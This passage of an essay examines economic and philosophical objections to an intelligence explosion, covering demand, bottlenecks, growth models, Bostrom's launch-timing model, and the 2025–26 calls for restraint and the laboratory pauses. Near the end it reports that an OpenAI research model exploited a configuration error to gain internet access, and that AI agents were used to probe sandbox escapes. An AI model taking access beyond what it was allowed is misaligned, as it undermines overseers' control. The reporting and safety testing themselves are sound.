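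Governments can also redistribute income. In the example, a tax of 25 percent on the owners' income raises 30 units, enough to restore the workers' total income to 60. Consumption rises to 105, so the economy needs only 45 units of investment to sell everything it produces. Jones argues more generally that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. Ford agrees, and much of his book is a plan to recapture lost wages through taxes and pay them out as income with incentives attached. In his paradox, he predicts what will happen if nobody adopts such a plan in time.

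Ford rejects the suggestion that machines could be the missing buyers. In an online comment, he says that machines' use of resources is intermediate consumption and that a person still has to buy the end product. He compares these resources to the steel in a car, whose value counts only when someone buys the car.

This is true of steel in a family car, but national accountants count a data centre as final investment in the year a company builds it, whether or not consumers ever buy what it produces. Even if the company later regrets building it, the computers will exist. Anton Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019) goes further and treats people and machines alike as entities that use up resources and supply services. In the extreme case of an economy with no people, machines would produce goods and use them to maintain and multiply themselves, so production does not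 logically require human consumers.

For machines to be buyers, they would have to control money. A company managed by AI systems could come close to this under current law if its shareholders let it spend all its profits on more computers. Slate Star Codex's argument against closed loops still applies at the start, since the shareholders have to agree to forgo those profits. But shareholders of fast-growing companies do this for years in the hope of a larger payment later.

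Ford partly concedes the point in a footnote. He writes that if something other than consumer demand drove production, the result would be a planned economy, and he recalls the clever mathematicians who tried to run the Soviet one. But the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs and space stations even though its consumers had little influence on what it produced. So a planned economy can fund one very large project, even if planning may be a poor way to run an economy.

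The remaining risk from the paradox is delay. A deep recession caused by automation could cut laboratories' sales and frighten their investors for years. Such a recession would stop an explosion only if owners, investors and governments all failed to replace the lost demand.

### Baumol's cost disease

Demand may also shift away from AI toward things AI can't do. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied the finances of the performing arts. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories produce far more per worker. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or people stop becoming musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people go on buying concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to the part of the economy where productivity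 improves least, and overall growth slows.

Nordhaus points out that the same mechanism can work in the opposite direction. Suppose people divide their spending equally between computing and concerts, and computing becomes ten times cheaper. Their response depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily they replace one thing with another when relative prices change. If it is 0.5, they buy more computing but not ten times more, and its share of their spending falls from 50 to 24 percent. If it is 2, they give up many of their concerts, and computing's share rises to 91 percent. If computing then improves by 10 percent a year and concerts don't improve, total consumption grows by about 2.4 percent a year in the first case and 9.1 percent in the second. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, at which the shares don't change.

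Nordhaus tested which case is closer to the truth using 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Over the whole period, the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to shrink slightly as a share of spending, so Baumol's disease has been the stronger force. But it lowered annual growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Six categories related to information technology gained share as their prices fell, though the pattern among them was not consistent.

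Even very willing consumers could not produce a singularity in this way, because growth would level off at the rate at which computing improves. Nordhaus argues that growth can keep accelerating only if information replaces labour in production. Computers and software, which he calls information capital, can then help make more computers and software, which help make still more.

Nordhaus checked this with a simulation in which the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. The economy looks fairly ordinary for decades, but after about 70 years growth becomes extremely fast. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, yet by year 80 their wages are growing by 200 percent a year, because total income grows faster than their share of it shrinks. This is a problem for Ford's argument,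 since workers in this economy become very rich consumers. The result depends on machines being good but imperfect substitutes for people. Nordhaus notes that the wages of workers whom machines could replace perfectly would fall along with the price of the machines.

### Nordhaus's six tests

If the American economy were approaching a singularity of this kind, several statistics should already be changing. Nordhaus examined them using data up to about 2015.

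| What should be happening | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates for 1948–2014 between 0.66 and 1.12, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
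| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | It was growing, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Industries that use computers show unexplained productivity gains | No broad acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

The last test addresses a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss most of the benefits of computing. If airlines' computers were improving much faster than statisticians thought, airlines would produce more than their recorded inputs could explain, and their measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus looked for such jumps in many industries, and only the computer industry itself stood out.

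The two positive tests gave distant dates. He set the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20 percent a year, which his simulation passes when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If the trend since 2000 continued, capital would reach that share around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He published the final version in 2021 and, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), again put growth of 20 percent at least 100 years away.

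*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) updates several of these indicators. It reports that capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. If that trend continued, the share would reach 80 percent in about 2120. The paper also cites newer estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which range from 0.3 to 0.7, so Nordhaus's test, previously ambiguous, now looks negative. The share of income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent in about 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computers have become far more powerful and widespread. In Jones's chart, American income per person still follows a line that rises 2 percent a year.

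So by Nordhaus's own criteria, the singularity is no nearer than it was. But extending old data in a straight line is a poor way to predict a process that is supposed to start slowly and then accelerate sharply. In his simulation, a straight line through the first few decades would also have missed the later acceleration.

A deeper problem with the elasticity is that past estimates describe how far firms could replace workers with the machines that existed, most of which could not do the workers' jobs. Adding more cranes, for example, does little to replace lawyers. If engineers build a machine that can do a lawyer's work, the elasticity itself changes. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which firms automate more tasks as they accumulate data. Output in that economy becomes infinite in finite time even without Nordhaus's assumption that capital and labour are easy substitutes.

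### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti build this distinction into their model. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Substituting one task for another is hard because a product usually needs all of them. A hospital can't make up for a missing surgeon with extra billing software. Total output depends mostly on the scarcest tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links.

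They first ask what would happen if machines suddenly became infinitely good at some set of tasks. If firms currently pay a share s of the economy's income for those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy. When σ is 0.5, an infinite supply of software would make the economy about 2 percent richer. When σ is 0.3, their preferred value, the gain is less than 1 percent. At that value, even infinite productivity in half of all human work, which accounts for about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20 percent.

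These results assume that everything else stays constant. They leave out what millions of programmers and office workers freed from their current jobs could do elsewhere, and what infinitely good software could invent. They also depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, the same automation of half of human work would more than triple output.

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti let automation feed back into research, so that better machines produce more ideas, which in turn improve the machines. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in American business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. This second result holds unless people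 must always perform some essential tasks. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and the numbers have already changed. In Jones's talk in May, growth in the fast case reached 13 percent by 2040. The historical measurements are also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic. When they halved ChatGPT's estimates, the minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and that of people in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

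Some readers think the model is too cautious about what AI will be able to do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it expects automation much sooner than Jones does. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. If so, the disagreement is largely about engineering, such as how soon machines will be able to rewire an old building or calm a confused patient at night.

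Erdil and Besiroglu, whose calculation of explosive growth assumes machines that can replace workers, reviewed the objections to it and concluded that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence is unwarranted. They are unsure how strictly governments will regulate AI, how much physical inputs will limit production, how fast automation can proceed, and how much abilities beyond the human level are worth economically. The last doubt is close to the objection from need. If nobody has much use for a mind better than the best human one, an economy of artificial workers may grow quickly by adding more of them, without much demand for smarter ones.

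Growiec and Prettner are less worried about physical inputs. They accept that energy and hardware could run short, but expect enough investment to remove at least some of these limits. Nordhaus gives a reason for optimism, noting that ENIAC needed about 55 watts for each operation per second, while a modern desktop computer needs roughly a ten-trillionth of that. But people have responded by doing far more computing, so these savings don't guarantee that a data centre can get enough electricity.

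### What bottlenecks do to demand

The bottleneck argument is about economic growth, while an intelligence explosion is about the capability of machines. Machines can improve quickly without the economy growing faster, as computers already have. If people preferred human musicians, nurses and priests to any machine, they might spend most of their money on human services, and growth might stay at 3 percent a year while machines in a few laboratories redesigned themselves every month. A bottleneck stops an intelligence explosion only if it is in research or cuts off research funding.

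Research could well hit bottlenecks, since experiments take time and chip factories take years to build. Jones adds that a computer can invert a matrix quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. However, bottlenecks attract money because the scarcest tasks earn the highest returns. This is partly why growth accelerates in Jones and Tonetti's model, where rising wages make it worthwhile to automate one task after another.

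Ford's paradox and the bottleneck argument also weaken each other. If many essential tasks still need people, those people are scarce, earn good wages and can buy things. If machines can do everything, wages may collapse, but then no shortage of human labour holds back growth, and investment in machines should be extremely profitable. A mix of the two is possible, in which a few people with scarce skills earn well and most others cannot sell their labour. Even then, total income is large, and the problem is its distribution.

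### When buyers have had enough

The last possibility is satiation. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would have satisfied their economic needs and face the problem of how to spend their leisure. Nordhaus, writing when most of that century had passed, saw no sign that people had had enough of either goods or leisure. But people can have enough of one product while still wanting others. For example, very few households would eat twice as much salt if its price halved.

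The key quantity for AI is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. As the price falls, buyers spend more in total if the elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1. In the second case, a laboratory's revenue will shrink as it keeps cutting its prices.

The research equation from growth theory shows how much this could matter. The calculation that follows is an illustration and not a published estimate. Suppose that A measures how much useful work AI does per dollar, so its price is 1/A. With an elasticity of η, customers buy an amount proportional to A^η, and they spend

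A^η × 1/A = A^(η − 1).

Laboratories put a fixed share of this revenue into research. If AI does the research, each dollar of it also buys A times as much work as at the start, so research effort S is proportional to A^(η − 1) × A = A^η. Putting this into the research equation gives

growth of A per unit of time = θ × A^(φ + λη).

As before, technology explodes if the exponent is above 1. With φ = 0.2, λ = 0.9 and θ = 0.05, the results are:

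| Elasticity of demand, η | Exponent, φ + λη | Revenue when AI is 10 times cheaper | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 32% of the starting level | Never |
| 0.95 | 1.055 | 89% | After about 360 years |
| 1 | 1.1 | 100% | After 200 years |
| 1.5 | 1.55 | 316% | After about 36 years |

In this case, the threshold for an explosion is an elasticity of demand of about 0.89, so demand determines whether one happens even if the difficulty of the science stays the same. Because the threshold is below 1, an explosion can happen even while customers spend less and less on AI. This is possible because the cost of research falls faster than the research budget.

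The illustration assumes that all the inputs to research get cheaper along with AI, which makes an explosion easier. If research instead depended entirely on inputs whose price stayed the same, such as electricity or laboratory time, S would rise only with revenue. The exponent would be φ + λ(η − 1), and an explosion would require an elasticity above 1.89. AI research presumably falls somewhere between these two cases, and the more it depends on inputs that don't get cheaper, the more elastic demand has to be for an explosion to happen.

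### How elastic the demand for AI is

Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied purchases of language models through the marketplace OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. Their preliminary estimate of the short-run elasticity was just above 1, which would be enough for an explosion in the generous version of the illustration but far too low in the strict one. Demand usually responds more strongly over several years than over a few weeks, because firms need time to find uses for a cheaper product. On the other hand, part of the response to a price cut may come from customers switching from a rival model, which does not increase total demand.

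Computers have a much longer record. Nordhaus calculated how strongly American firms shifted their capital towards computers as prices fell. He measured the elasticity of substitution, which should be close to the price elasticity for something that makes up a small part of all capital. His estimates were 1.33 for 1965–89, 1.05 for 1989–2000 and 0.60 for 2000–15. In the illustration, the first value would produce an explosion in about 50 years and the last would produce none. The elasticity for software was higher in the latest period, at 1.25. AI is software that needs many computers, so either figure might be the better guide.

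The falling numbers for computers are the best evidence for satiation. Firms in the 1970s wanted to run many calculations they could not afford. By 2010 most offices had as much computing power on each desk as the staff could use, so a cheaper computer mainly saved money.

Later, however, AI gave firms a reason to buy enormous quantities of computers again. An elasticity measures how people respond when the same product gets cheaper, so it cannot show how they will respond when the product can do something new. A company that has enough AI to answer its customers' emails will not buy more because the price has halved, but it may buy much more if the next model can also design its products. The elasticity in the illustration should therefore cover the total response to a better A, including new uses as well as lower prices, and no study of today's prices can measure that.

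Demand might also run out after an explosion has begun, but AI could still become far more efficient before the explosion ended. Suppose that η is 1.5 until AI is 100 times as efficient as at the start, which takes about 33 years in the illustration, and then drops to 0.5 because buyers have run out of uses. Efficiency (A) is then growing by 63 percent a year, and its growth begins to slow, as the objection predicts. About 18 years later, growth has fallen to 13 percent a year, and AI is 10,000 times as efficient as at the start.

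### Funding that does not depend on sales

All of this supposes that research money comes out of revenue, but investors or a government could supply it instead.

If η is 0.5, revenue from customers alone would never support an explosion, but outside funding could make up the difference. Suppose the laboratories start with a research budget of $10 billion a year. When AI has become ten times cheaper, their revenue supports only $3.2 billion of research a year. If outside funders keep the total at $10 billion, adding $6.8 billion at this point, S rises in proportion to A, the exponent returns to 1.1, and technology explodes after 200 years, as it would with stronger demand. When AI is a thousand times cheaper, revenue supports about $0.3 billion and the funders pay the other $9.7 billion. They never pay more than $10 billion a year, although the amount of research their money buys keeps growing.

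A smaller subsidy works in principle but may take far too long. A steady budget of $1 billion, with no funding from revenue, would lead to an explosion after about 1,600 years.

Private investors would probably not provide this money if they foresaw that demand would grow too slowly to make up for falling prices. With an elasticity of 0.5, each improvement shrinks the market they hope to profit from, unless a laboratory has so little competition that it can keep its prices up. Investors who wrongly expected strong demand would pay for some years and then stop. Satiation is therefore a serious threat to an explosion that depends on commercial funding. It is a much smaller threat if a government supports the explosion because it wants better weapons or fears a rival's, since a defence ministry does not need customers and $10 billion a year is a small part of a great power's military budget.

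## Whether humanity needs a superintelligence and could decline one

A government that pays for AI without waiting for customers will usually say that its country needs the technology. Opponents argue that nobody needs a superintelligence, so people can simply choose not to build one.

### What a claim of need must show

If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask what she needs it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* uses this example to introduce a dispute about whether needs matter independently of what they are for. The political theorist Brian Barry thought they don't, because a claim of need always refers to some further end, and only that end is worth arguing about. For example, an arsonist's need for a match gives nobody a reason to hand him one.

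In *Claims of Need* (1985), the philosopher David Wiggins answered that "need" has a second sense, in which the purpose is already part of the meaning. In this sense, people need whatever they must have to avoid harm, so it would be odd to ask what a starving man needs food for. How much a need matters depends on how bad the harm would be, how urgent it is to prevent it, and whether anything else would do. Wiggins reserved the term "vital needs" for cases where the harm is grave, the need is hard to change, and there is hardly any substitute.

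In *Necessity and Desire* (1984), Harry Frankfurt gave no special moral weight to needs that exist only because of a desire a person could give up. He distinguished these from needs that come from a desire the person can't get rid of, such as an addiction, and needs that don't depend on desire, such as a sick person's need for medicine. A company's need for a superintelligence to overtake a competitor is of the first kind, unlike the need of a patient whose disease only a superintelligence could cure.

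Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, doubts that "need" has two senses. He thinks that "need", like "must", always means that something is necessary to meet a standard, and that context determines which standard. The disagreement matters little for a superintelligence, because on either account anyone who says humanity needs one has to name the harm it would prevent or the end it would serve, and show that nothing else could do the same.

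Colton adds in *To Have a Need* that people need things that reduce danger. A family needs a smoke alarm even if its house never burns down. This matters because most people who say humanity needs a superintelligence claim that it would lower some risk.

A need is different from the things that can satisfy it. Everyone needs protection from hazards in their surroundings, but people in the Arctic need different equipment from people in a malarial swamp. A superintelligence is at most one way of satisfying a more basic need, such as health or safety. Anyone who claims that humanity needs the machine itself must show that no other method would work in time, and that the machine would not cause as much harm as it prevented.

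### Survival

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, but he did little to show that its survival required such a machine. He suggested that such machines might solve the problems that microbes and people had created. Since he published the paper a few years after the Cuban missile crisis, he may well have been thinking of nuclear war.

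Humanity has survived for six decades without the machine, but this is only weak evidence against the word "early", because people may have been lucky. If the risk of extinction had been 0.5 percent a year, humanity would still have had a 74 percent chance of surviving for sixty years.

Late in his life, Good no longer believed that humanity needed the machine, but he still expected somebody to build it. James Barrat, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), quotes an autobiographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He also thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

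The science fiction writer David Brin made a similar argument in the 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity. He thought a singularity was very likely because the alternative was too awful to accept. Nuclear and biological weapons were spreading to more nations, groups and individuals, and he expected disaster unless sanity and wisdom grew quickly too.

The awfulness of the alternative isn't evidence that a singularity will happen. It could be a reason to want one, but Brin says people need wisdom, and a machine that is very good at designing machines might not provide it. Such a machine might even make dangerous weapons easier to build. Brin also thought that education and good judgement in the West were at a record high and might keep improving, so his argument supports better schools and institutions at least as well as it supports a superintelligence.

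### The lives lost by waiting

Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed argument that humanity needs a superintelligence, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die before long without it. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could develop treatments for both.

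His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If the treatments added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

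A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall each year as researchers make the machine safer, while people go on dying in the meantime. In his model the best moment to launch is when

risk of catastrophe = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5 percent), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07 percent), and r is how fast the risk falls. If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 19 percent. At that point, waiting another year would lose as many years of life as it saved. About 2.5 percent of people would die during the year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch.

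The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if people launched today | Research removes 1% of remaining risk a year | Research removes 10% a year | Research removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When research is very slow, waiting often isn't worth it because too many people would die before the risk fell much. When research is very fast, a short wait is enough.

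The harm in this argument is serious enough to meet Wiggins's standard, and it doesn't depend on anyone's optional desires. But the people who suffer it have different needs. Under the same formula, with a 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent safety progress, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months before launch, while someone who expects to live another 70 should want to wait about 14 years. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and argues that giving priority to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch.

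The comparison with surgery also has an important flaw. The patient will die without the operation, but humanity can continue after everyone now alive has died. Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people alive now. For anyone who also cares about future generations, a 19 percent chance of preventing them from existing is much harder to accept. A surgeon also needs the patient's consent, while whoever launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on eight billion people, including those who refuse.

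When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, he warned that a full judgement would have to include important factors he had left out. This did not satisfy Haggstrom. In *Full speed ahead*, he considers the paper a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

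Other supporters of superintelligence appeal to wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. He calculates how much risk a planner who wanted to maximize people's expected well-being would accept, given different assumptions about how much people gain from extra consumption.

In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. The planner should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss from the 1 percent risk equals the gain from 10 percent growth. For an average American, a year of life is now worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio starts at roughly 6.

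The answer then depends on how fast the ratio rises as people get richer. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility. If c is consumption relative to today's level, the ratio is 6 + ln(c). It reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer, after 40 years of use and a total extinction risk of 33 percent. Suppose instead that each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. The ratio is then 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when people are 57 percent richer. The planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

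If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner should stop once the ratio reaches 5. It is already 6, so the planner shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption. Jones says he made up both risk levels for illustration. But few people would claim to know whether the true figure is 1 or 2 percent, and in his model that difference can change the best choice from 40 years of use to none.

In a second model, the planner takes the whole risk at once, and successful AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that the planner should accept. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 if each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the last.

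| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent. On Jones's scale, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. They can therefore gain at most one-seventh of the maximum, or about 14 percent. With future benefits discounted, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide about half of that gain anyway, which leaves about 7 percent.

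Longer lives change the result so much because dying of old age and dying in a catastrophe are the same kind of loss, whereas more possessions may be of little use to someone who already has plenty. Jones also finds that caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future much less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if people live no longer, because extinction would destroy more. If people live twice as long, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would also benefit.

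That last figure is hard to believe. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and anyone who agrees should accept less risk than his tables suggest. But his comparison between wealth and health doesn't depend on the exact figures. People in rich countries have a weak case for needing a superintelligence to increase their consumption. The very poor have a stronger one, and Jones expects them to accept greater risks. Most of the case for need therefore has to come from medicine.

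### Whether narrower systems would do

If people need medicine, a machine that is good at medicine might be enough. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a similar argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A system with only one or two of these properties can be a powerful tool that people still control, and he expects such tools to deliver most of what people hope to get from AI. He wants governments to prevent the combination of all three by limiting the computing power developers may use and making them strictly liable for harm.

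Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took a similar position in November 2025. He announced that Microsoft would work towards a "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very capable systems that serve people, stay within limits and mostly concentrate on particular problems. Medical diagnosis was one of his main examples. In a test on difficult published cases, a Microsoft system diagnosed about 85 percent correctly, while experienced doctors who were not allowed to look anything up diagnosed about 20 percent correctly.

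This is good evidence that a machine can be far better than people at something important without being better at everything. But Microsoft got its best result by building this narrow system on one of OpenAI's general models. A model that can read any medical paper and reason about any patient is already fairly general, so it may be hard to keep improving such tools without approaching the machine Aguirre wants to rule out.

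In Bostrom's model, how long to wait before launching a superintelligence depends heavily on how much other medicine can reduce mortality. With a 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent safety progress, the best wait would rise from 9 years to 32 if other medicine cut the death rate by 90 percent. In a similar example from Bostrom, people who expect such a breakthrough within five years might sensibly postpone the launch for 50. He thinks AI just short of the human level is unlikely to bring large reductions in mortality quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of patients. But a superintelligence's treatments might have to do the same. If trials take up most of the time, a superintelligence's advantage over a good research tool would be smaller than he assumes.

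Nobody knows whether narrow systems can slow ageing, so nobody has shown either that humanity needs a superintelligence for its health or that narrow systems are enough. People can find out by trying narrow systems first, which would lead to more deaths only if a superintelligence would otherwise have arrived safely and sooner.

### Disinclination and prevention

Chalmers claims only that an intelligence explosion will happen if nothing defeats it, so his argument leaves room for people to decline one. Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, and he divides these into disinclination, where those who could take the next step don't want to, and active prevention, where somebody stops them.

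The objection from need relies on people not wanting to build the machine. This can work without laws or inspectors, but only if nobody who could build it wants to. Chalmers notes that an AI system might also not want to create its successor, either because people designed it that way or because it realizes that a successor would not serve its interests. Good had the same worry about his selfish machine.

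Active prevention can work even if a few people disagree, but someone has to pay for it and keep it up. Chalmers thought governments might hold back AI for some time by legal, financial or military means, though it was not obvious to him that they could do so forever. Lack of need can support either defeater, because it makes people less inclined to build the machine and reduces what a country gives up by enforcing a ban. But a country that has no use for the machine may still want one if it expects its rival to have one, as in the two games between rival developers.

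### Technologies that people have declined

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected examples of restraint in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) to correct the impression that people never hold back a valuable technology. Her list includes human cloning, genetic modification of people, geoengineering, nuclear power and much medical research. AI Impacts later looked for cases where people had passed up large gains for reasons of safety or ethics. Its examples include nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines.

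Grace's cases include vaccines against group A streptococcus, which kills about half a million people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, after a small study raised fears that a vaccine might cause rheumatic fever. So people can hold back even a technology that would meet a vital need if they fear it enough.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that such restraint is more common than it looks. Abandoned projects leave fewer traces than technologies that were built, so people who look at history overestimate how often others go ahead. He is probably right about this bias, but many abandoned projects were impractical or useless, and those provide little evidence about whether people could decline a machine that works.

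Restraint has also failed in serious ways. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons and then expanded its secret programme to make them. Its officials suspected that the Americans were cheating too. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, although scientists widely regarded the procedure as premature and Chinese guidelines prohibited it. A court sent him to prison, and no wave of edited babies followed. His breach did limited damage, but a single breach could do far more if the first superintelligence gave its builder a decisive advantage or escaped everyone's control.

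Most of these restraints arose from danger or moral objections, since people rarely prohibit something merely because nobody needs it. South Africa is an exception. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. He said the deterrent had become superfluous because the Cold War had ended and Cuban troops had left Angola. Historians suspect that his government also didn't want to leave the bombs to its successor. South Africa could give them up because the threat that had led it to build them was gone. A country in an AI race might do the same if it stopped fearing its rivals, but calling the machine unnecessary would not remove that fear.

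### Calls for restraint in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people soon signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The institute also polled 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI at all, or at least not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured the current fast and lightly regulated development.

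The statement comes fairly close to the argument from lack of need, because it begins by saying that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity and then treats superintelligence as a separate goal. But the concerns it lists are dangers, ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. Its demand for public support would let voters refuse a safe superintelligence just because they see no use for it. We can't tell from the poll how many would, since it grouped people who wanted to wait for safety with those who wanted no superhuman AI at all. The institute also had an obvious interest in the result.

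In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to stop. They explained that no company or country wants to slow down alone under such intense competition. The letter also says that AI could make the future dramatically better, and one signatory expects everything from cures for diseases to an understanding of the cosmos.

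The signatories fear that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. According to the objection from need, nobody would want machines they couldn't understand. The signatories assume that people will want them, and see the difficulty of understanding them as a reason for caution.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on 12 September the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. They said they wanted to put safety ahead of growth, even at a cost, and two of the companies then acted on this.

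### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days.

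On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the decision and the company wanted more time to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. That wait directly delays the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, but two weeks is very short.

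The company did not stop all its research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued and would make up for some of the delay. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January.

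He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Bostrom describes this kind of pause as a front-runner using up its lead. He finds it relatively attractive because it needs no large enforcement system and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A pause that ends this way can't be a permanent refusal. He also expects a pause to improve safety most once developers have a machine that is ready to become a superintelligence, because researchers can then test the actual system. Anthropic paused before training its new model, so its pause may improve safety less than an equally long one later would.

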